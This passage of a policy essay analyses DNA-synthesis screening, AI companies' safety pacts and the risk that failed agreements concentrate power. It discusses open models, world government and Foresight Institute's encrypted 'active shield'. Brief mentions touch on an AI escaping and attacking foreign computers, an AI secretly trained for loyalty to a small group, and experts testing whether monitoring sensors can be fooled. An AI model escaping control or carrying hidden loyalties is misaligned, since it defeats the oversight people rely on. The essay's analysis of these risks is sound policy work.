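The federal screening policy does not cover private buyers. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and that a future president could revise the policy. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further, but Congress has not passed either. According to an early summary by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, the Senate bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for everyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or the machines that produce it.

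Other governments are also moving toward mandatory screening. The European Commission has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. The UK's existing guidance, from 2024, is voluntary, but the government has made mandatory screening a priority. In June 2026 IFP said that no such mandate was yet in force.

Western laws alone would not be enough to reach IFP's target. By its count, the United States has about 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, and the EU has 11%. If only these companies screened orders, coverage would be 36%, well below the level at which benefits become large in the model. Adding China's 33% would raise the total to 69%. Leading Chinese suppliers have already improved their screening, and voluntary screening elsewhere would help, but coverage seems unlikely to reach 80% without China.

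A treaty may not be the only way to get foreign suppliers to improve their screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that they might adopt American rules to keep access to American customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had begun using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. One example is weak evidence, but it shows how a national rule can influence a foreign company that never agreed to it. Such rules will not influence suppliers that sell nothing to Americans.

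Screening may also become less effective. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new laboratory techniques and AI agents could make many current checks inadequate. They write for Sentinel Bio, a funder that supports screening. They are working on improvements and remain optimistic, but say they would move on to other measures if screening stopped being worthwhile. A voluntary code can adapt to such changes quickly, while a law has to give officials the power to update its standards.

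### Outsiders in AI

Chinese AI companies are not part of the White House accord, but they have made their own promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about their work. These promises resemble those American companies made to the Biden White House, and none is as strong as the Seoul promise to stop. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, when it helped publish a risk framework with danger thresholds.

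Chinese laboratories also face binding rules. Since 2023 companies in China have had to assess the security of many generative AI services before offering them to the public, although officials have paid more attention to political content than to loss of control over AI. But American companies and Chinese laboratories cannot check how the other side applies its promises.

Openly released models raise a different problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone with suitable computers can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. The number of people able to misuse a dangerous ability could rise from a few companies' staff to many thousands. With that many people, the formula for the unilateralist's curse gives a high risk even if p, the chance that any given person misuses the ability, is tiny.

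Mistral, a French company that releases many of its models openly, told Axios that it would highlight the risk of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Outsiders can study an open model more thoroughly, and may find faults that its developer missed. This is a good argument for openness while a model's possible harms are modest, but it is much weaker once a model could help one person cause a catastrophe, because finding the fault after release does not remove the copies people already have.

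The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The gap may be larger than benchmark scores suggest, and Amodei estimates a longer American lead over China. On either estimate, a dangerous ability that the leading laboratories discover would soon be available to people outside their agreement.

### How much a leaders' agreement buys

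Anthropic's six-week delay could gain the world no more time than Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival. Similarly, an agreement among all the leading laboratories could gain no more than their lead over those outside it. Suppose that at full speed the leaders would reach some dangerous ability in 12 months and the followers in 20. If the leaders stopped completely, the agreement would delay that ability by eight months. If they only halved their pace, the delay would be the same, because they would need 24 months and the followers would still get there first.

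Slowing down does have an advantage over stopping, because the leaders would keep some lead for 16 months at half speed but only eight if they stopped.

The followers might also slow down without agreeing to anything, because they learn from the leaders' publications and products and sometimes train their own models on the leaders' outputs. If a slower frontier reduced the followers' speed by a quarter, they would need almost 27 months. The leaders, at half speed, would arrive first after 24 months, and the world would gain a full year. The value of an agreement among leaders therefore depends heavily on how much the followers' progress relies on the leaders' work.

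How much an agreement among a few leaders helps also depends on what people do before the followers catch up. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, eight months may be long enough to repair the most important ones before followers have a similar model. The agreement could then provide most of the benefit of a universal one. Eight months would probably not be enough to protect everyone from a new kind of pathogen. And if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI, the delay helps only if researchers learn how before the followers build one.

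Amodei rejects a pause partly because of those who would stay outside it, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan combines cooperation with China and controls on chip exports, which can conflict. Export controls give the leading laboratories a longer lead and so more time to be careful, but they also give China a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is a way of holding it back.

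The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December.

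An incident channel could be valuable if an AI system escaped in one country and began attacking computers in another, since each government might otherwise blame the other for the attack. The channel helps with damage that has already begun, but it does not limit what anyone trains or let either side inspect the other, and a government could decide not to call. It also offers little reassurance about secret work, since the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme while belonging to a treaty that banned one.

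### Measuring the outsiders

Once the new American policy on DNA is in full force, researchers could test whether suppliers that serve federally funded laboratories screen orders better than suppliers with only private customers. They should publish the overall results without naming companies, so that nobody can use them to find a careless supplier. If both groups screened equally well, the voluntary code and pressure from customers would deserve more credit than they now get. Congress would have a strong reason to cover the whole market if suppliers with only private customers did much worse. Tests in countries without a mandate would show whether access to American customers is enough to make suppliers screen without a treaty.

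In AI, the most informative measurement would be how quickly followers catch up when the leaders slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to show this and involves only one company. If all the leading companies waited 60 days, Epoch AI or a similar group could compare the gap between leaders and followers before and after. If the gap shrank by the full 60 days, the followers were advancing independently, and a longer agreement would have to include China and the developers of open models. If the gap hardly changed, a few companies could slow the whole field for some time.

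Companies could also record, for each dangerous ability a leading model acquires, how long defenders take to deal with it and how long an openly released model takes to acquire it. If defenders were regularly ready before the open model had the ability, an agreement among most laboratories might be enough. Where the open model came first, 99% compliance would offer little protection, and the case for rules that also bind the remaining 1% would be much stronger.

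## Do failed agreements lead to a dangerous concentration of power?

Supporters of voluntary agreements fear that if outsiders undo an agreement among the leading laboratories, frightened people will turn to a central enforcer. *Gaming the Future* describes this danger as the second of two traps. In the first, "small kills all" (the proliferation trap), technology becomes so cheap that a few people can cause mass destruction. In the second, "civilization suicide" (the centralisation trap), people trying to escape the first create an authority whose own failure or capture would be catastrophic.

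There is a good argument that a central enforcer would be dangerous. The evidence that failed agreements produce one is much thinner.

### A single point of failure

Foresight Institute's chapter reasons roughly as follows:

1. A world government could stop every dangerous individual only by monitoring everybody who came near the technology and acting at once against any threat. It would need more surveillance and weaponry than any government has ever had.
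2. Power on that scale would attract people who wanted to abuse it, and they would compete harder for it the greater it was.
3. Choosing honest leaders would not solve the problem, because others could blackmail or overthrow them.
4. If the government made a terrible mistake, no outside power could correct it or take its place.
5. Countries that feared such a government might attack first to prevent its creation, so even the attempt could start a war.

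The argument depends mostly on step 1. The less an authority can do by itself, the weaker the later steps become, and a would-be tyrant would gain little by taking control of an agency like the IAEA.

Step 5 has some historical precedent. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell proposed a plan for permanent peace in which the West would threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons. Western governments did not take his advice.

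People can sometimes check a bad government by refusing to carry out its orders. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Foresight Institute worries that automated weapons would remove this safeguard, because a machine will carry out an illegal order unless someone has designed it to refuse. A central enforcer armed with such weapons could be harder to stop than the one Russell imagined.

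The chapter takes part of its argument from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson credits global governance with real benefits, such as suppressing war between states. He also calls it a single point of failure that raises the risk of global suicide and an entrenched totalitarian regime. Another post on Overcoming Bias compares a civilisation to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person must get through about 1,000 months without turning suicidal. Even a monthly risk of 0.07% would leave only a 50% chance of living that long.

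Readers objected that elections and slow legislatures stop governments from acting on a passing mood, and that war between states is a more likely cause of mass death. Both objections are fair. The arithmetic also applies to rival nuclear powers, which have to avoid nuclear war every year.

Hanson adds a slower danger, which he calls rot. Large software systems and legal codes become so tangled over time that people can hardly change them, and he suspects the same might happen to a world government. When a country decays, its neighbours can overtake it, but a world government would have no neighbours to do so. But rot would also make a permanent tyranny less likely, since the tyranny would decay too. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected the first world government to promise too much and end badly, with many people vowing never to try again.

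Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* describes existing forms of government as not up to managing a whole world. Its main concern is a competent future world government with bad goals, which it does not expect soon. The argument is about the coming centuries, so it has little force against an AI treaty that countries might sign in the next few years.

### Why tyrannies have ended

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which killed more than 100 million civilians, did not last. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

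Caplan thinks the successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as communist Albania did, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because its officials would have no better society to envy and it could stagnate without any risk of invasion. New technology, such as brain scans that could detect secret doubters before they rose to power, might help it too.

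He puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. The 5% and 25% figures imply that he gives a single world government at most a 20% chance, since 20% of 25% is 5%.

Caplan admits that these figures are guesswork. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, also rates it as less pressing than some other problems because it would take several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself.

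Caplan's estimates are still useful for comparison. He thinks nearly all the danger comes from countries disappearing, so a treaty that left them independent would carry a small fraction of the risk. But he worries that such a treaty could eventually end their independence. A global environmental agency strong enough to achieve its aims would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and might grow into a political union, as the European Economic Community partly has.

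Britain left the European Union in 2020 without a war. A right to leave preserves some of the competition between governments that Caplan values. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence would preserve less of it, because a country that left would lose its large chip clusters and might still face strikes on its AI facilities. The draft is closer to the centralisation trap than the Montreal Protocol is, though it falls well short of a world government.

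### After a disaster

A failed agreement could most obviously lead to a dangerous concentration of power if it didn't prevent a catastrophe and people then accepted emergency powers in the hope of preventing another. Caplan worries about a version of this in which exaggerated fears of doom become the reason for a world government.

Emergencies have concentrated power within countries. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Hungary's parliament let the prime minister rule by decree with no fixed end date. It repealed that law in June, but the government kept using decrees for years under later emergency declarations.

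The record is different between countries. After the Second World War, states created the United Nations, but Ronn observes that it cannot effectively police its most powerful members. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work, with no veto over punishments. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to accept inspections while the United States still had the only bombs. After Covid-19, states spent more than three years negotiating a pandemic agreement. The text they adopted in May 2025 expressly denies the World Health Organization any power to impose lockdowns or vaccination.

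Two of the worst disasters of the past century made states guard their independence, even as some governments took more power at home. None of these emergencies began with laboratories breaking an agreement. A worse catastrophe might change how states respond, but it might also leave the world too disorganised to build a global authority.

### Watching everyone

A different failure could lead to mass surveillance. If someone outside an agreement ignored it and made a dangerous pathogen, governments might decide they had to watch everyone capable of doing the same.

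No government is known to have concentrated power dangerously because laboratories broke an agreement. The nearest case involves the US National Security Agency (NSA), which developed a system called ThinThread that encrypted data about individuals and revealed it only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. According to Peterson and colleagues, the programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its eventual replacement lacked the filtering and encryption. Much of the public did not learn how far NSA surveillance had grown until 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. Two years later, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

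ThinThread's fate is a warning, because officials gave up the safer design before the disaster, when they were under less pressure. The 2015 reform is more reassuring, but it depended on a leak and a legislature that could overrule the agency, and there might be neither under a world government.

Governments can also monitor supplies instead of people. Screening DNA orders and tracking AI chips affect far fewer people than Bostrom's "freedom tag" would. Monitoring supplies works as long as a dangerous project needs something that few companies sell. Surveillance is therefore a more serious worry for biology than for frontier AI, because cheap benchtop machines may eventually let people make their own DNA.

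### A pact that becomes a cartel

Leading companies could also defeat an agreement's purpose while complying with it. They might first limit dangerous training, then set entry conditions that no newcomer could meet, and then use their position to raise prices.

Companies in other industries have used safety to limit competition, as makers of steel conduit did when they kept plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code. AI companies have so far only been accused of this, and the accusation has yet to be tested in the subscribers' lawsuit.

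Cartels, like voluntary safety agreements, are hard to sustain because each member gains by cheating. A cartel's high prices also attract newcomers. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research in 2006 and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, although some survived for decades.

Governments can make cartels last much longer by keeping competitors out. An exemption combined with a licence that only the leaders could obtain would be more dangerous than either alone. Even then, the usual result would be expensive products and slower innovation. But the harm could become catastrophic if the members controlled AI far more capable than anyone else's.

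### One national AI project

If companies could not restrain themselves, a government might take over their work or merge it into a single project. The United States has not nationalised any frontier AI company, but some people want it to. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction should not be in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes nationalisation and describes such demands as a feature of every major technological revolution.

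Atomic physics offers the closest precedent. The 1939 appeal for physicists to stop publishing collapsed within months. By 1942 the US Army was running the Manhattan Project, and a 1946 law gave the government a monopoly on reactors and bomb materials, which it held until 1954. Although a single state project followed the failed voluntary agreement, its main cause was fear of a German bomb, and the United States would probably have started it even if every physicist had stopped publishing.

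The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not lead to a world government, and it ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. This precedent may be a poor guide to AI. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that private companies built the leading AI models and already sell them to the public.

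The most careful discussion of a centralised project is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Merging the Western projects would end the race between them. It would also pool their chips, which might give the United States a large enough lead over China to slow down when the work became most dangerous. A single project could also spend more on guarding its secrets.

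Each advantage has a possible drawback. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, which would leave the American lead no larger. Spies would have a stronger motive to attack the one project that mattered. A project with no Western competitor would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would lose access to them.

Forethought considers it very unclear whether centralising AI development in a single project would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. A single project could have outside auditors and limits on what it may do, but its leaders might ignore them once they were powerful enough. They could not get rid of a rival company so easily. Somebody might also secretly train the AI to be loyal to a small group, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover this.

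This is a strong argument against a single project, but its strength depends partly on how safe several competing projects would be. Forethought considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the worst effects of a race between Western companies. Two years later, Congress still hasn't done so. More projects also mean more chances that one of them builds something nobody can control, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. If regulation keeps failing, the case for a single project will get stronger.

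If nobody restrains the race to build AGI, the company that wins it might concentrate power without any treaty or enforcer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice, if AI then improves itself fast enough. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the others. Caplan replies in his chapter that modern communications would almost certainly stop the leader from keeping such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do this. The leading AI companies are now only months apart, which supports Caplan, unless automated research lets one of them pull away.

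### What has followed past failures

The table shows what followed six attempts at restraint that failed, weakened or ended. It leaves out the restraint on mirror bacteria because that one is still holding.

| Restraint | What followed | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic secrecy appeal, collapsed in 1939 | Wartime secrecy and the Manhattan Project | One national government |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, mostly lifted in 1975 | NIH guidelines | A public funder and some local authorities |
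| Biological Weapons Convention, secretly broken by the Soviet Union | Failed talks on inspections | No international body |
| Bird flu pause, ended in 2013 | American funding rules | Public funders |
| Norm against gene-edited babies, broken in 2018 | A new criminal law in China | National courts |
| AI companies' pledges to pause, weakened by 2026 | The White House accord, alongside laws in California and the EU | Several governments, but nobody for the accord |

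None of these failed agreements led to a global authority. In biology, a funding rule or a national law usually replaced the agreement, and the people in charge could often revise it, as NIH did. The one case that produced a single powerful project occurred during a world war.

Six cases are weak evidence that failed agreements don't lead to a global authority. Even if each failure had a 40% chance of leading to one, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in six. Two of the biological agreements also ended because the researchers themselves decided to lift them, and none of the failures killed a large part of the world's population, as supporters of the voluntary view mainly fear one would. The cases do count against the broader claim that people who lose faith in voluntary restraint will turn to a single authority, because so far they have mostly turned to their own governments.

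### Many enforcers, or none

A mandate does not need a single enforcer. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that a few major powers can handle many global problems by cooperating. Such powers produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, for instance, so an agreement among them could cut emissions sharply even if smaller states did nothing. Frontier AI fits this description well because the leading companies are in two countries.

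Even a joint AI project could have many owners. Forethought has discussed one modelled on Intelsat, which several countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61% of the shares, and its stake shrank as others joined. An AI project like this would still concentrate technical power in one organisation, but no single president would control it.

Supporters of mandates can also accept that a central enforcer would be dangerous but think it the smaller danger. Bostrom warns in his paper on the vulnerable world that a system capable of total control creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. He weighs that risk against the devastation of civilisation. In correspondence with Caplan, he suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than present arrangements do. Caplan answered that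 any world government would begin as a democracy, but that if it later turned totalitarian, no free country would be left. Yet he agrees that if humanity is otherwise doomed, a small chance of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil".

Caplan estimates that moving from many countries to one would raise the probability of lasting world totalitarianism from 0.1% to 25%. If such totalitarianism is exactly as bad as extinction, a world government would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. Somebody who puts that risk at 10% should reject a world government, while somebody who puts it at 50% and trusts the government to remove most of it might accept. A treaty that left every country independent would need to reduce the risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Caplan's figures are guesses, and he thinks an eternity of totalitarianism might be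 worse than extinction, but the gap is so wide that the treaty would look far safer than the world government even if the figures were badly wrong.

In IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, James Hughes replies to such fears by complaining that critics notice what governments do wrong and overlook what happens without them. He argues that Stalin's worst excesses affected the average person less than the lack of a government affects people in Somalia. That comparison seems doubtful given the Soviet famine of the early 1930s. His broader point still holds, since refusing to build any enforcement leaves the proliferation trap in place.

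Critics of relying on voluntary agreements also argue that governments are most likely to seize unlimited powers when they have no limited ones ready. If that is true, fear of a central enforcer is a reason to pass a narrow law early. In discussing its own proposal, the Foresight Institute similarly argues that if nobody tries to build a system with internal checks, people will end up with one that has none.

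### Watching one another

Foresight Institute's proposal for avoiding both traps is a "multipolar active shield", a network of automatic defences that belongs to many parties who do not trust one another. It would work in three stages:

1. Sensors monitor dangerous equipment and encrypt what they record.
2. Software checks the encrypted records for signs that everyone has agreed on in advance, and reveals information to people only if it finds one.
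3. Machines stop the dangerous activity. The parties also monitor each other's parts of the network, and if one misuses its part, the rest can overpower it.

Peterson and colleagues compare encrypted monitoring with two other kinds. Surveillance from above tends to lead to abuse. A system in which everybody can watch everybody, including officials, would expose abuses but destroy privacy. Encrypted monitoring resembles a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else about a suitcase's contents.

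Some of the necessary mathematics exists. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it followed a rule without revealing the data it used.

There are also simpler precedents. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, have inspected each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency since the early 1990s. Around the same time, American, Russian and IAEA experts began developing equipment that could examine a sealed container of plutonium from a weapon and show only a green or red light, to avoid revealing the weapon's design. They never put it into regular use, but it was a small version of what Foresight Institute has in mind.

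False alarms would be a problem on a larger scale. If a network checked 100,000 laboratories every day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce ten false alarms a day. Officials would either open the private records of thousands of innocent laboratories each year or start ignoring the alarms. Dishonest owners could also feed false information to the sensors. A participant who secretly leaked data would be hard to catch, because the system is designed to conceal the data it collects.

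The last stage is the most dangerous. A network able to disable everyone's weapons would give a huge advantage to whoever switched it on first. A country that expected its rival to do so might attack beforehand, even if neither wanted a war. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a milder form of this problem with missile defences, since a country with a good enough shield might dare to strike first. They agreed to limit such defences in 1972. Foresight Institute says it has "no simple answer" to the danger that its own proposal could provoke a first strike. It also admits to a great fear that the network would itself be "a permanent military takeover".

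Its preferred remedy is for all parties to switch on the system together. The United States and China would have to agree to give up much of their military advantage and trust each other to act at the agreed time. Countries able to do that could probably agree on an ordinary inspection treaty first.

A more modest version would keep the monitoring but leave out the enforcement machines. Each country would see the same alarms and decide how to respond, as states do now when the IAEA reports a violation. This would be slower than an automatic shield and might not stop a fast-spreading pathogen. But it would give nobody a new weapon and would suit AI data centres, which are large and few enough to monitor without watching everyone.

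### What would settle the question

The next serious AI or biological incident will provide some evidence, because researchers could compare countries that already had a specific law with those that had relied on promises. If the countries without a law gave their leaders broader powers and left those powers in place for longer, critics of the voluntary view would be right that early legislation limits the damage. If the countries that already had inspectors and licences granted the broadest and longest-lasting powers, supporters of the voluntary view would have good reason to fear even modest mandates.

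Records of what governments do with emergency powers over laboratories after an emergency ends would also help. If the powers expired on schedule or courts struck them down, that would suggest the centralisation trap is easier to escape than critics fear. If a government kept one company's computers under its direct control for years afterwards, that would be a bad sign, especially if it had promised to return them.

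Two governments could test mutual monitoring long before they relied on it for anything important. Each could install sensors at one of the other's civilian data centres for a year. During that time, each government's experts would try to fool the sensors in their own country and extract secrets through the ones their government had installed abroad. If the experts failed at both, countries could verify limits on AI without giving a central body much power. If they succeeded easily, countries would still face a hard choice between weak promises and intrusive inspection.
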